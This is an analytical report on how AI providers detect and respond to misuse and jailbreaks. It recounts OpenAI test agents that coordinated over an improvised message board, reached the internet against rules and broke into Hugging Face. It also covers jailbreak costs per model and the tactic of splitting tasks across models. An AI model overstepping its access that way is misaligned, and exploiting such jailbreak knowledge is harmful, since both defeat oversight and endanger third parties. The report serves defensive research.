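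Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reports. This finding is reassuring but hard to interpret. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, attackers may have preferred models with weaker ones, or some misuse may have escaped notice. Cases that outsiders discover first are better evidence of what a provider misses. For example, an outside security firm told Anthropic about the attack on Mexican government agencies.

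### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and they attacked Hugging Face to find material that would help them with the test. The case is useful for judging log review under favourable conditions, because OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems, could examine what they did and had no customer's privacy to protect. It offers no evidence about deterrence, because no customer had deceived a provider. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

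| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the public internet |
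| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), but both companies agree that it ended on 13 July. OpenAI took another week to recognise its own agents as the attackers. Its investigators identified them within about a day of starting to follow up the alert of 19 July.

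The response could have started much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On the time condition, detection was quick and gave plenty of warning, but the staff who could have stopped the test did not think they needed to. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages.

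Comparing records revealed the connection between the two companies. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Each company may have only part of the evidence until someone combines their logs, because a provider's logs may show what an AI system did without revealing that it caused harm, while a victim's logs show the harm but often not who was behind it.

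The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that further review by METR, an AI research institute, raised the number of agents directly involved from one or two to roughly 700. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's findings appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended, so they could not limit the damage. They can still help prevent future attacks, because a company that knows hundreds of agents cooperated will look for a different remedy than if it believed only one had misbehaved.

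The volume of evidence explains some of the delay. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed, and investigators had to find the few that mattered. A review's findings also depend on who sets its scope. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This period includes the break-in but not the 27 June alert, which OpenAI covered in its own report.

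### Keeping records without reading them

Stored conversations can contain medical details, legal advice, unpublished research and company plans. A thief could steal any copy, a court could demand it, or an employee could misuse it. Many of the businesses that Anthropic consulted, especially in regulated industries, accepted the security case for storing data but found it difficult to use models on those terms. Some operate under rules about who may see certain information.

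Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes keeping the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. They send warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the exchanges.

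OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays on the customer's computers or, in another version, on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. If the automated check finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and may share the content, for example to appeal a decision.

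Both designs still allow review across many requests, which zero data retention would otherwise prevent. They also help with stolen keys, because a bank's security team, for example, can tell more easily than an AI company whether a bank employee sent a strange request at three in the morning. They are less effective against new attack methods. If the provider's investigators cannot read a successful jailbreak, they may not learn how it worked unless the customer agrees to share it, and other customers remain exposed in the meantime.

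A more serious problem arises if the customer is the attacker. Under Anthropic's design, a front company set up by a criminal group or a state would receive the warnings about its own conduct and could adjust its behaviour. Anthropic can reduce this risk by carefully choosing which organisations to admit. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives its own signal, though it must decide whether to ban the customer knowing only the category and severity of what happened.

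Some traffic to the most capable models still goes unrecorded. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal business applications while the company introduces the new system. Live classifiers continue to check these exchanges, and Anthropic can withdraw the option if it finds misuse, but it will have fewer ways to find it. These customers are probably trustworthy, but their credentials could be stolen, and Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

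OpenAI also lets approved customers keep their content out of its logs, but it reserves the right to end this for particular models and customers if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to an honest business but also warns a dishonest one that it is under suspicion.

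### Too few reviewers, and models without logs

Someone has to judge the alerts, however a company stores its data. Suppose a monitor produces 1,000 alerts a day and ten of them are real. A reviewer who reads 100 will find one real alert on average, and after some weeks of dismissing the other 99 may dismiss that one too. Customers could review the alerts instead, and they know their own organisations, but a small firm may have no security staff. Automated reviewers avoid this fatigue, but they share some of the weaknesses of the filters that the attacker has already defeated, particularly if the developer trained both on the same examples.

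Reviewers also have to act in time. They may not get to a Friday evening alert until Monday, and suspending the account until then will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, possibly including an urgent repair.

Logs and after-the-fact review don't help when someone runs an open-weight model privately, because the developer receives no record to store or search. An attacker can also use a private model for the most revealing part of a project and a commercial one for the rest, so the commercial provider has records of only the less suspicious work. Any other evidence has to come from outside the AI company, such as a supplier's orders or a victim's record of the intrusion.

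## How quickly a provider must respond to a broken safeguard

Once a provider learns of a working jailbreak, it has to repair the safeguard or restrict the system before serious harm follows. Clymer and colleagues worked out how a developer might decide how long it has, as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. A red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and a mathematical model converts that time into expected harm per year. The developer also promises to correct any dangerous weakness within one month.

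### From red-team hours to yearly harm

The measurement starts with a set of harmful requests that experts choose to represent the steps of one route to large-scale harm. Red team members try to get answers to these requests in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each member that shows how many requests they fulfilled against the time they spent.

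Account bans would keep interrupting such a test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team estimates this time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers cannot try.

The test needs a similar correction when the developer repairs safeguards frequently. If updates came only every 24 hours, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests fulfilled before the next update. The experts in the example believe that a real novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

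The next step is to turn these times into risk. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts per year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. Attackers differ in how much time *t* they will invest before giving up, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of that time. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds, the yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

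where the integral runs over all times from zero upwards. The integral is simply the average chance of success across short and long attempts.

The developer calculates this risk with different versions of *p*. Write *p*₀ for the chance of success when the assistant does not exist, *p*₁ when attackers can use it without any safeguards, and *p*₂ when they can use it with the safeguards in place, and number the risks in the same way. The harm that the guarded assistant adds is then

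*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀.

Experts estimate *p*₀, and they estimate *p*₁ with the help of tests of what the model can do. The red team's results supply the link from *p*₁ to *p*₂. Suppose an attacker with the unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and let *E*(*r*) be the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Then

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

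The safeguards only delay the attacker's project. If an attacker needs 30 days to make 90 requests at three a day, and another 40 days to get past the safeguards, the chance of success on day 70 is the same as on day 30 without safeguards. The safeguards provide protection because some attackers give up during the delay.

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, and 70% of them give up after 30 days while the other 30% continue for 70 days. Suppose also that finding a universal jailbreak takes 40 days, after which the assistant answers everything.

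| Situation | Success in a 30-day attempt | Success in a 70-day attempt | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 5% | 0.15 |

If each successful attack causes $1 billion of damage, the assistant adds $620 million a year to the existing risk without safeguards and $120 million with them. The developer compares the $120 million with the limit it has set. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use immediately, the 40-day delay disappears and the added risk rises towards $620 million a year.

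The paper's formula for *R*₀, the risk with no assistant, appears to contain a misprint, because it uses *p*₁ where the paper's definitions require *p*₀. With *p*₁, *R*₀ in the example would correspond to 0.65 successes a year, and the guarded assistant would seem to prevent half a success a year. Safeguards can only delay an attacker in this model, so *p*₂ is never greater than *p*₁, and with this formula every guarded assistant would pass the test, however weak its safeguards were.

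Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model "with highly uncertain parameters". The number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience all come from expert judgement. The model also assumes that success depends only on time, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose its numbers so that the errors overstate the risk. A developer that overstates the risk too much, however, may restrict a system unnecessarily.

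### Three months in the simulation

A low estimate of added risk before release may not last, because far more people will look for weaknesses afterwards. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working for as long as the system is available. Testers may spend months searching and may use jailbreaks found online or bought with a novice's budget. If the developer predicts from their results that the added risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, if that fails, to restrict access.

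To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen date the safeguards stop working for everyone. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the faster pace of an attacker with an unguarded assistant. The researchers averaged many runs and looked at how the yearly rate of harm changed after that date.

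The risk climbed quickly and then levelled off at a higher value. With the example settings, it took three months to pass the limit. A developer that corrects the problem within one month would therefore act in time, even if it had to restrict access because it couldn't find a repair.

The delay arises because a novice who starts a simulated project on the day the jailbreak appears still has months of work ahead, so few additional attempts succeed in the first weeks. The result depends on the type of harm. Clymer and colleagues say that a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

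Even with slow projects, the developer has less time than it seems. The three months start when the safeguard fails, but the promised month starts only when the developer identifies the danger, which leaves about two months for discovery. If an attacker has used a jailbreak for ten weeks before anyone else finds it, and the repair takes another four, the developer has kept its promise, but the safeguard has been broken for 14 weeks and the three-month deadline has passed.

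The simulation also assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year and that the jailbreak does not change their number or timing. A published jailbreak could easily change both. People deterred by the safeguards might decide to try, and those waiting for a weakness might all begin in the same week.

The simulation assumes that the date of the jailbreak and the date of each attempt are unrelated. A group with a private jailbreak also violates this assumption, because the date of its attempt depends on the date of the jailbreak. The group can finish everything that doesn't require the AI system, wait until its equipment and people are ready, and only then send its first harmful request.

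The simulation is harsher than this case in one respect, because everyone in it gets the jailbreak. A private jailbreak helps only its owner, so it may add little to the total number of attempts. But the owner's single attempt probably has a much better chance of success than a novice's, and it would barely change the developer's average over many novices.

### What fits into a 30-day gap

The importance of speed and timing is easier to see in a smaller example, also invented. Suppose 12 attempts a year begin at evenly spaced times, and a safeguard stays broken for 30 days. If an attempt takes *h* days from start to harm, it fits inside the gap only if it begins at least *h* days before the repair. The expected number that both begin and finish in the gap is

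12 × (30 − *h*) / 365,

or zero if *h* is more than 30. The table compares this with what happens if all 12 attackers wait for the jailbreak and begin on the first day, and with a provider that makes the repair in three days.

| Time from start to harm | 30-day gap, even starts | 30-day gap, all start at once | 3-day gap, even starts | 3-day gap, all start at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
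| 7 days | 0.76 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 0.95 | 12 | 0.07 | 12 |

For a 90-day project, a one-month response is enough whether or not the attackers coordinate. For a seven-day project, a three-day response is enough but a 30-day response is not. For a one-day project, cutting the response from 30 days to three prevents more than nine-tenths of the harm from attackers who start at random times, but none of the harm from those who are ready when the safeguard breaks.

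The zeros in the first row somewhat understate the risk because they count only completed attacks. Attackers keep any answers they got before a repair. If a 90-day project needs the AI only during its first 20 days and the repair comes on day 30, an expected 0.33 attempts would start early enough to get all their answers before the repair. Those attempts could then continue without the AI.

All these figures also assume a given length for the gap. With a private jailbreak, the gap lasts until somebody else discovers the method, and faster engineering does not speed up that discovery. A provider that can make a repair in three days may therefore still leave the safeguard broken for months.

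Clymer and colleagues think a developer probably could not update its safeguards quickly enough against harms that happen much faster than the ones they model, and they leave such threats as an open question. They also think their kind of argument is hard to make for any harm that needs only a few requests. For slower threats, they recommend that developers practise their response before release, much as other organisations hold emergency drills.

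A provider can gain time by separating the first response from the repair. It might block a whole category of requests within an hour of learning about a jailbreak and restore most of them once it has a better fix. Anthropic's classifiers have an adjustable safety margin, which the company could widen in an emergency. But a wider margin helps only if the jailbroken exchanges still score close to the threshold. If the jailbreak makes a dangerous request look entirely harmless, a modest change in the margin will not catch it, and the provider may have to withdraw the function or the model.

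### Repairing from a few examples

Blocking the exact wording of a known jailbreak is quick but achieves little, since an attacker can change a few words. A useful repair has to cover the method, but the provider may have only one or two examples of it. One solution is to have a language model write many variations of the reported attack and train a classifier on them. The training data also includes harmless requests that resemble the attacks, so that the classifier doesn't start refusing ordinary users.

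Alwin Peng and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 under the name "rapid response". After seeing one example of each attack strategy, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed more from the examples, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. However, the researchers measured these reductions on prepared sets of attacks. Such results can overstate protection once attackers adapt, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences.

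The developer in the safety case adds each jailbreak it learns of to the training data of both the assistant and the classifiers. To test how well these repairs work, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of each jailbreak the red team finds and giving each variant to a different tester. The developer can then observe how long each tester keeps getting answers as the updates arrive. This provides many more trials than waiting for testers to find new jailbreaks, which might happen only a few times a year.

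Some jailbreaks would take a long time to patch because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model, a possibility that Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for. For example, attackers can use a model's ability to follow instructions in many languages and formats to disguise a request, and the developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse for everyone. In these cases the 24-hour update achieves little, and the developer must restrict access as a last resort.

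Frequent updates may give some protection even against unreported jailbreaks. Each update changes the classifiers slightly, so a method that worked in March may fail in June. The attacker can check only by trying it on the live system, which creates a record and risks setting off an alarm. A provider cannot rely on this effect, because it cannot know which private methods an update has disabled, but frequent updates do make jailbreaks held in reserve less dependable.

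### Paying for early warning

Unlike monitoring, a bug bounty can alert a provider to a jailbreak through an outsider's report before anyone has used it to cause harm. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 after a brief suspension, it invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for the model through HackerOne.

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for weaknesses in AI systems, says that it receives hundreds of submissions each month. This shows that outsiders will search for weaknesses if somebody pays them, but the number of submissions is a poor measure of how many dangerous weaknesses remain, because many reports probably describe the same few methods, or jailbreaks that give no useful help.

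Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that researchers who find a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about it, and that the field needs the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago. Anthropic's programme, announced about a month earlier, covers one kind of misuse of one model. A researcher who finds that the same method works on four companies' systems may have to deal with four sets of rules while the jailbreak continues to work, and may never contact a company that has no rules.

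Against an attack without warning, the value of a bounty program depends mainly on whether bounty hunters find the same weakness as the attacker. Suppose they rediscover 10% of attackers' private jailbreaks each month. An attacker who needs three months then has a 27% chance of losing the jailbreak before finishing, which is a serious risk to a long project, while one who needs a week has about a 2% chance. The 10% figure is invented, and the true rate may be much lower for a method that took a specialist team months to develop.

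Paying more would attract better researchers and raise this rate. But the developer in the safety case pays black-market sellers no more than a novice could, so it does not try to outbid a funded group or a state. A seller whom such a buyer has offered $200,000 has little financial reason to accept a $15,000 bounty, and a group that finds its own jailbreak has no reason to sell it.

### Deciding what to repair first

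A provider with many reports and limited staff has to decide which to handle first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework's purpose is to rank successful jailbreaks so that organisations can fix the most serious first.

The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

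| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools and models | About as much help as the model would give without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and an attacker cannot adapt it | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
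| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone overload a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain unless it produced a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum holds that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still do harm, and that ordinary measures, such as enforcing the provider's usage policy, should deal with it.

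The ratings depend on a comparison with existing tools, so a provider would need to repeat them as other models improve. Otherwise, it would spend time on weaknesses that no longer matter.

Anthropic's earlier draft adds up scores on four similar measures, then lets the company raise the result but not lower it below the calculated level. Reasons to raise it include having no fix available soon and the chance that the jailbreak could be combined with another known weakness. The company can also raise the result for a narrow or unreliable method that has already produced something very dangerous, such as a serious and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. This last rule is valuable against attackers who need only one answer.

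Both scales reflect a move away from treating all successful jailbreaks as equally serious. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard that would judge a jailbreak by its outcomes and impact. Kumari notes that Microsoft would likewise base an incident's severity on consequences such as unauthorised access rather than on the technique.

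Rating jailbreaks by expected harm can understate the danger of a surprise attack. Suppose one jailbreak is public and fairly powerful, scoring 2 for gain, 2 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery, a total of 10. Another, which took a specialist team months to develop, scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope, 2 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 8. Fixing the public one first makes sense if the provider mainly fears the thousands of people who could copy it. A provider worried about a state or a funded group should be at least as concerned about the other, because the months of specialist work that keep its discovery score at 0 are no obstacle to such attackers.

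The provider can rate the second jailbreak only because somebody reported it. An attacker may have found the method earlier and already be using it, so a low discovery score is weak evidence that nobody else knows it. Searching stored exchanges for past uses would help the provider find out, and the results could justify changing the order of repairs.

Security teams met a related difficulty with software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two systems used alongside CVSS scores. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC uses a series of questions to help an organisation decide how urgently to act. EPSS relies on a long record of exploited flaws. No comparable record exists for jailbreaks, and it would miss most private ones anyway.

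The Forum is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Adding a measure of how soon harm could follow an answer would bring the framework closer to the reasoning in the safety case. None of the four scores measures this, yet the 30-day example shows that it determines how fast the provider must respond. Two jailbreaks with the same rating may need very different deadlines if one helps an attacker plan a campaign over several months and the other produces an exploit that works within the hour.

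## Attackers who choose the weakest model or combine several

A provider that fixes every jailbreak within an hour still protects only its own model, and an attacker it blocks can try another company's. FAR.AI therefore concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models attackers can reach. If so, a company that spends heavily on safeguards may mostly change which model attackers use.

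A short formula makes the claim precise. Let *a*ᵢ be the ability of model *i* at the attacker's task and *b*ᵢ the cost of getting past its safeguards. If the task requires ability *a*, the attacker pays

*B*(*a*) = min { *b*ᵢ : *a*ᵢ ≥ *a* },

which is the lowest cost among the models that are good enough. Suppose model A is the most capable and costs $100,000 to break. Model B is slightly less capable and costs $300, and model C, an open-weight model well behind both, costs almost nothing. A task that C can handle is then almost free, and one that needs B costs $300. A's safeguards affect the price only for tasks that neither B nor C can do.

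The claim depends on attackers being able to find out which model is weakest and switch to it, and on that model being good enough for what they want to do. The claim matters only if some models are much harder to break than others.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI measured those differences in June and July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums, into 1,500 complete attacks. They assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. They then ran the same 1,500 attacks on each model.

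The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
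| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The two lower prices are the researchers' average spending on queries per jailbreak found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it is reliable. A second estimate that accounts for this is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's headline that both models broke for under $300 is therefore true of Gemini only by the first method, though few attackers would care about the difference.

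For the two models that resisted the attacks, the researchers could calculate only a lower bound on the cost of a successful attack. If *n* attacks all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so after 1,000 failures the rate could still be about 0.3%. By the same reasoning, they estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

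That bound is weak evidence about skilled attackers. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, also withstood all the attacks in FAR.AI's test, but the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. At $100 an hour, that is $600. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, but $14,200 is not a reliable estimate of what an expert would need to spend.

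The prices understate the cost of attacking the cheap models for other reasons too. They cover only queries, not the work of building the tools or any accounts the attacker loses to bans. FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

FAR.AI's announcement says that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 obtained harmful information in every domain, but the full report records no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The automatic grading may be part of the reason. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human judgements, it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. Ten attacks did reach the threshold on the earlier Grok 4.3, but the true number of universal biology jailbreaks on the newer models may not be zero.

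### Finding the weakest model and switching to it

Attackers can now look up which models are weak, because independent testers publish rankings. In its August index, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. Such rankings put pressure on companies that do badly, but they also help attackers avoid attention. An attacker who starts with the weakest model may never need to try the others, where failed attempts could alert the companies that run them.

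How the models rank depends on the test, however. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single requests and attacks that continued over a conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single requests but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, about 8%. The failure rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single requests to 73% in conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88% of the time in conversations, but about half as often with its reasoning mode turned on.

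Rankings also go out of date quickly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026 that already included Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a fixed set of attacks could easily miss.

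None of this protects us much, because an attacker needs to find only one model that is weak enough, and can do that without ranking the models precisely. Testing a model costs a few hundred dollars, so even a novice could afford to test several.

Switching models is also fairly easy. An attacker may need a new account and perhaps a different jailbreak, because only some of FAR.AI's techniques worked well across models and domains.

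DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, shows how little effort the switch can take. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three attacks requiring little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain, from biological weapons to cyberattacks. The quickest took an attacker about 15 minutes and the slowest two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

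The quickest attack was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version of the model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have put a filter in front of the model, so releasing the parameters does not fully explain the failure.

### Whether the weakest model is good enough

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. An attacker who uses it therefore gets roughly the abilities the best closed models had in August 2025.

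For many crimes that is enough, since writing a convincing fraudulent email doesn't require the latest model. It may not be enough for finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software, where Claude Mythos Preview could do things that earlier models could not. The weakest-model claim therefore becomes less accurate as fewer models can do the task, and a single company's safeguards do the most good when only one or two models can.

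Attackers have not always chosen the easiest model to misuse. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in 2025, and an operation against Mexican agencies also relied on Claude. These attackers presumably valued a capable agent enough to put up with its safeguards and the risk of a ban.

### Combining models that are safe alone

An attacker may be able to use a capable model and a compliant one together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is plainly harmful. A strong model will do the first, and a weak model with poor safeguards can do the second. The strong model never produces anything harmful, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it.

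One of their experiments measured how often models could write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged the results on 300 such tasks. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never succeeded alone because it refused. The table shows how often four open-weight models succeeded alone, after dividing the task into parts, and together with Claude.

| Open-weight model | Alone | Alone, with the task divided | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
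|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Dividing the task helped very little when the same model did both parts, and the two Mistral models did worse that way. The gain came from adding Claude. Success also tended to rise when either model was more capable, so Jones and colleagues expect this kind of misuse to become more serious as models improve. They found similar effects with hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images.

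These tasks were far less serious than a catastrophic attack. The programs were at the level of an advanced programming class, and today's open-weight models could probably write many of them without help. Combining models still matters for tasks that open-weight models can't do alone, but nobody knows how many of the most dangerous projects have a harmful part that is easy enough for a weak model.

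The experiment shows that developers can miss risks when they test a model alone. Claude 3 Opus had a success rate of zero on its own, but adding it to Llama 2 70B raised the rate by about 39 percentage points. Jones and colleagues recommend that red teams test a model in combination with others and keep testing for as long as it is in use. A closed model that passed its tests in March may add more risk after another company releases a better open-weight model in June, even if the closed model hasn't changed.

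The developer would find it hard to act on a bad result, because it cannot refuse ordinary programming work. Monitoring that links the parts of a divided task within one service doesn't solve this either, since the harmful part never reaches the strong model's provider.

### What a model can know about its user

This problem may have no solution inside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more general argument that a model usually lacks the context to tell misuse from ordinary use. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way a model could reliably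 refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails.

They make the same point about biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biological engineering in general. They conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, can check the links in a message regardless of who or what wrote it.

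Narayanan and Kapoor think refusal training has some use, and they accept that some content is harmful in any context. They also see an advantage in closed models, whose providers can review an account's past requests.

*ai safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of the points it responds to but objects to a blanket rule. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it.

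FAR.AI's test requests support that reply. Half are technical questions that the researchers chose because they have little or no legitimate use in the form asked, so a model can refuse them without knowing anything about the user. Outside experts largely agreed with these choices in biology, nuclear threats and cybersecurity, but less so in chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge has more industrial uses. So how far Narayanan and Kapoor are right varies by field and request.

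Even where context is missing, refusals stop an attacker from asking the best model for the whole plan, which is the easiest way to get the strongest help. The attacker must instead divide the project into harmless-looking parts, find another model for any parts that still look harmful, and notice when the pieces do not fit together. Jones and colleagues automated some of this for short programming tasks, but a long laboratory project would demand much more judgement. The need for such expertise is a serious obstacle for a novice but a much smaller one for a group with specialists.

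A later study by the UK AI Security Institute weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting claims. They wrote that the information a bioterrorist would need was readily available online and that the hard part was the practical work. In the study, non-experts with AI models did much better at planning how to recover a virus than those who had only the internet.

### Open-weight models and the time before they catch up

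Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out its filters and train away its refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Closed models have a similar weakness if the provider lets customers train them further. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that such training could make GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro comply with harmful requests, as it did with an open-weight DeepSeek model. But the provider of a closed model, unlike the developer of an open-weight one, can inspect the training data, keep its filters running or withdraw the service.

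Several research groups have tried to build refusals that survive further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, examined such defences in several case studies. It found that they are extremely hard to evaluate and that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. A developer can try only some kinds of further training, while an attacker who has the parameters can keep trying others in private. The paper advises developers to limit their claims to precisely defined attackers. For instance, a developer might show that a safeguard survives a certain amount of training on certain data, but not that it will survive whatever an attacker tries.

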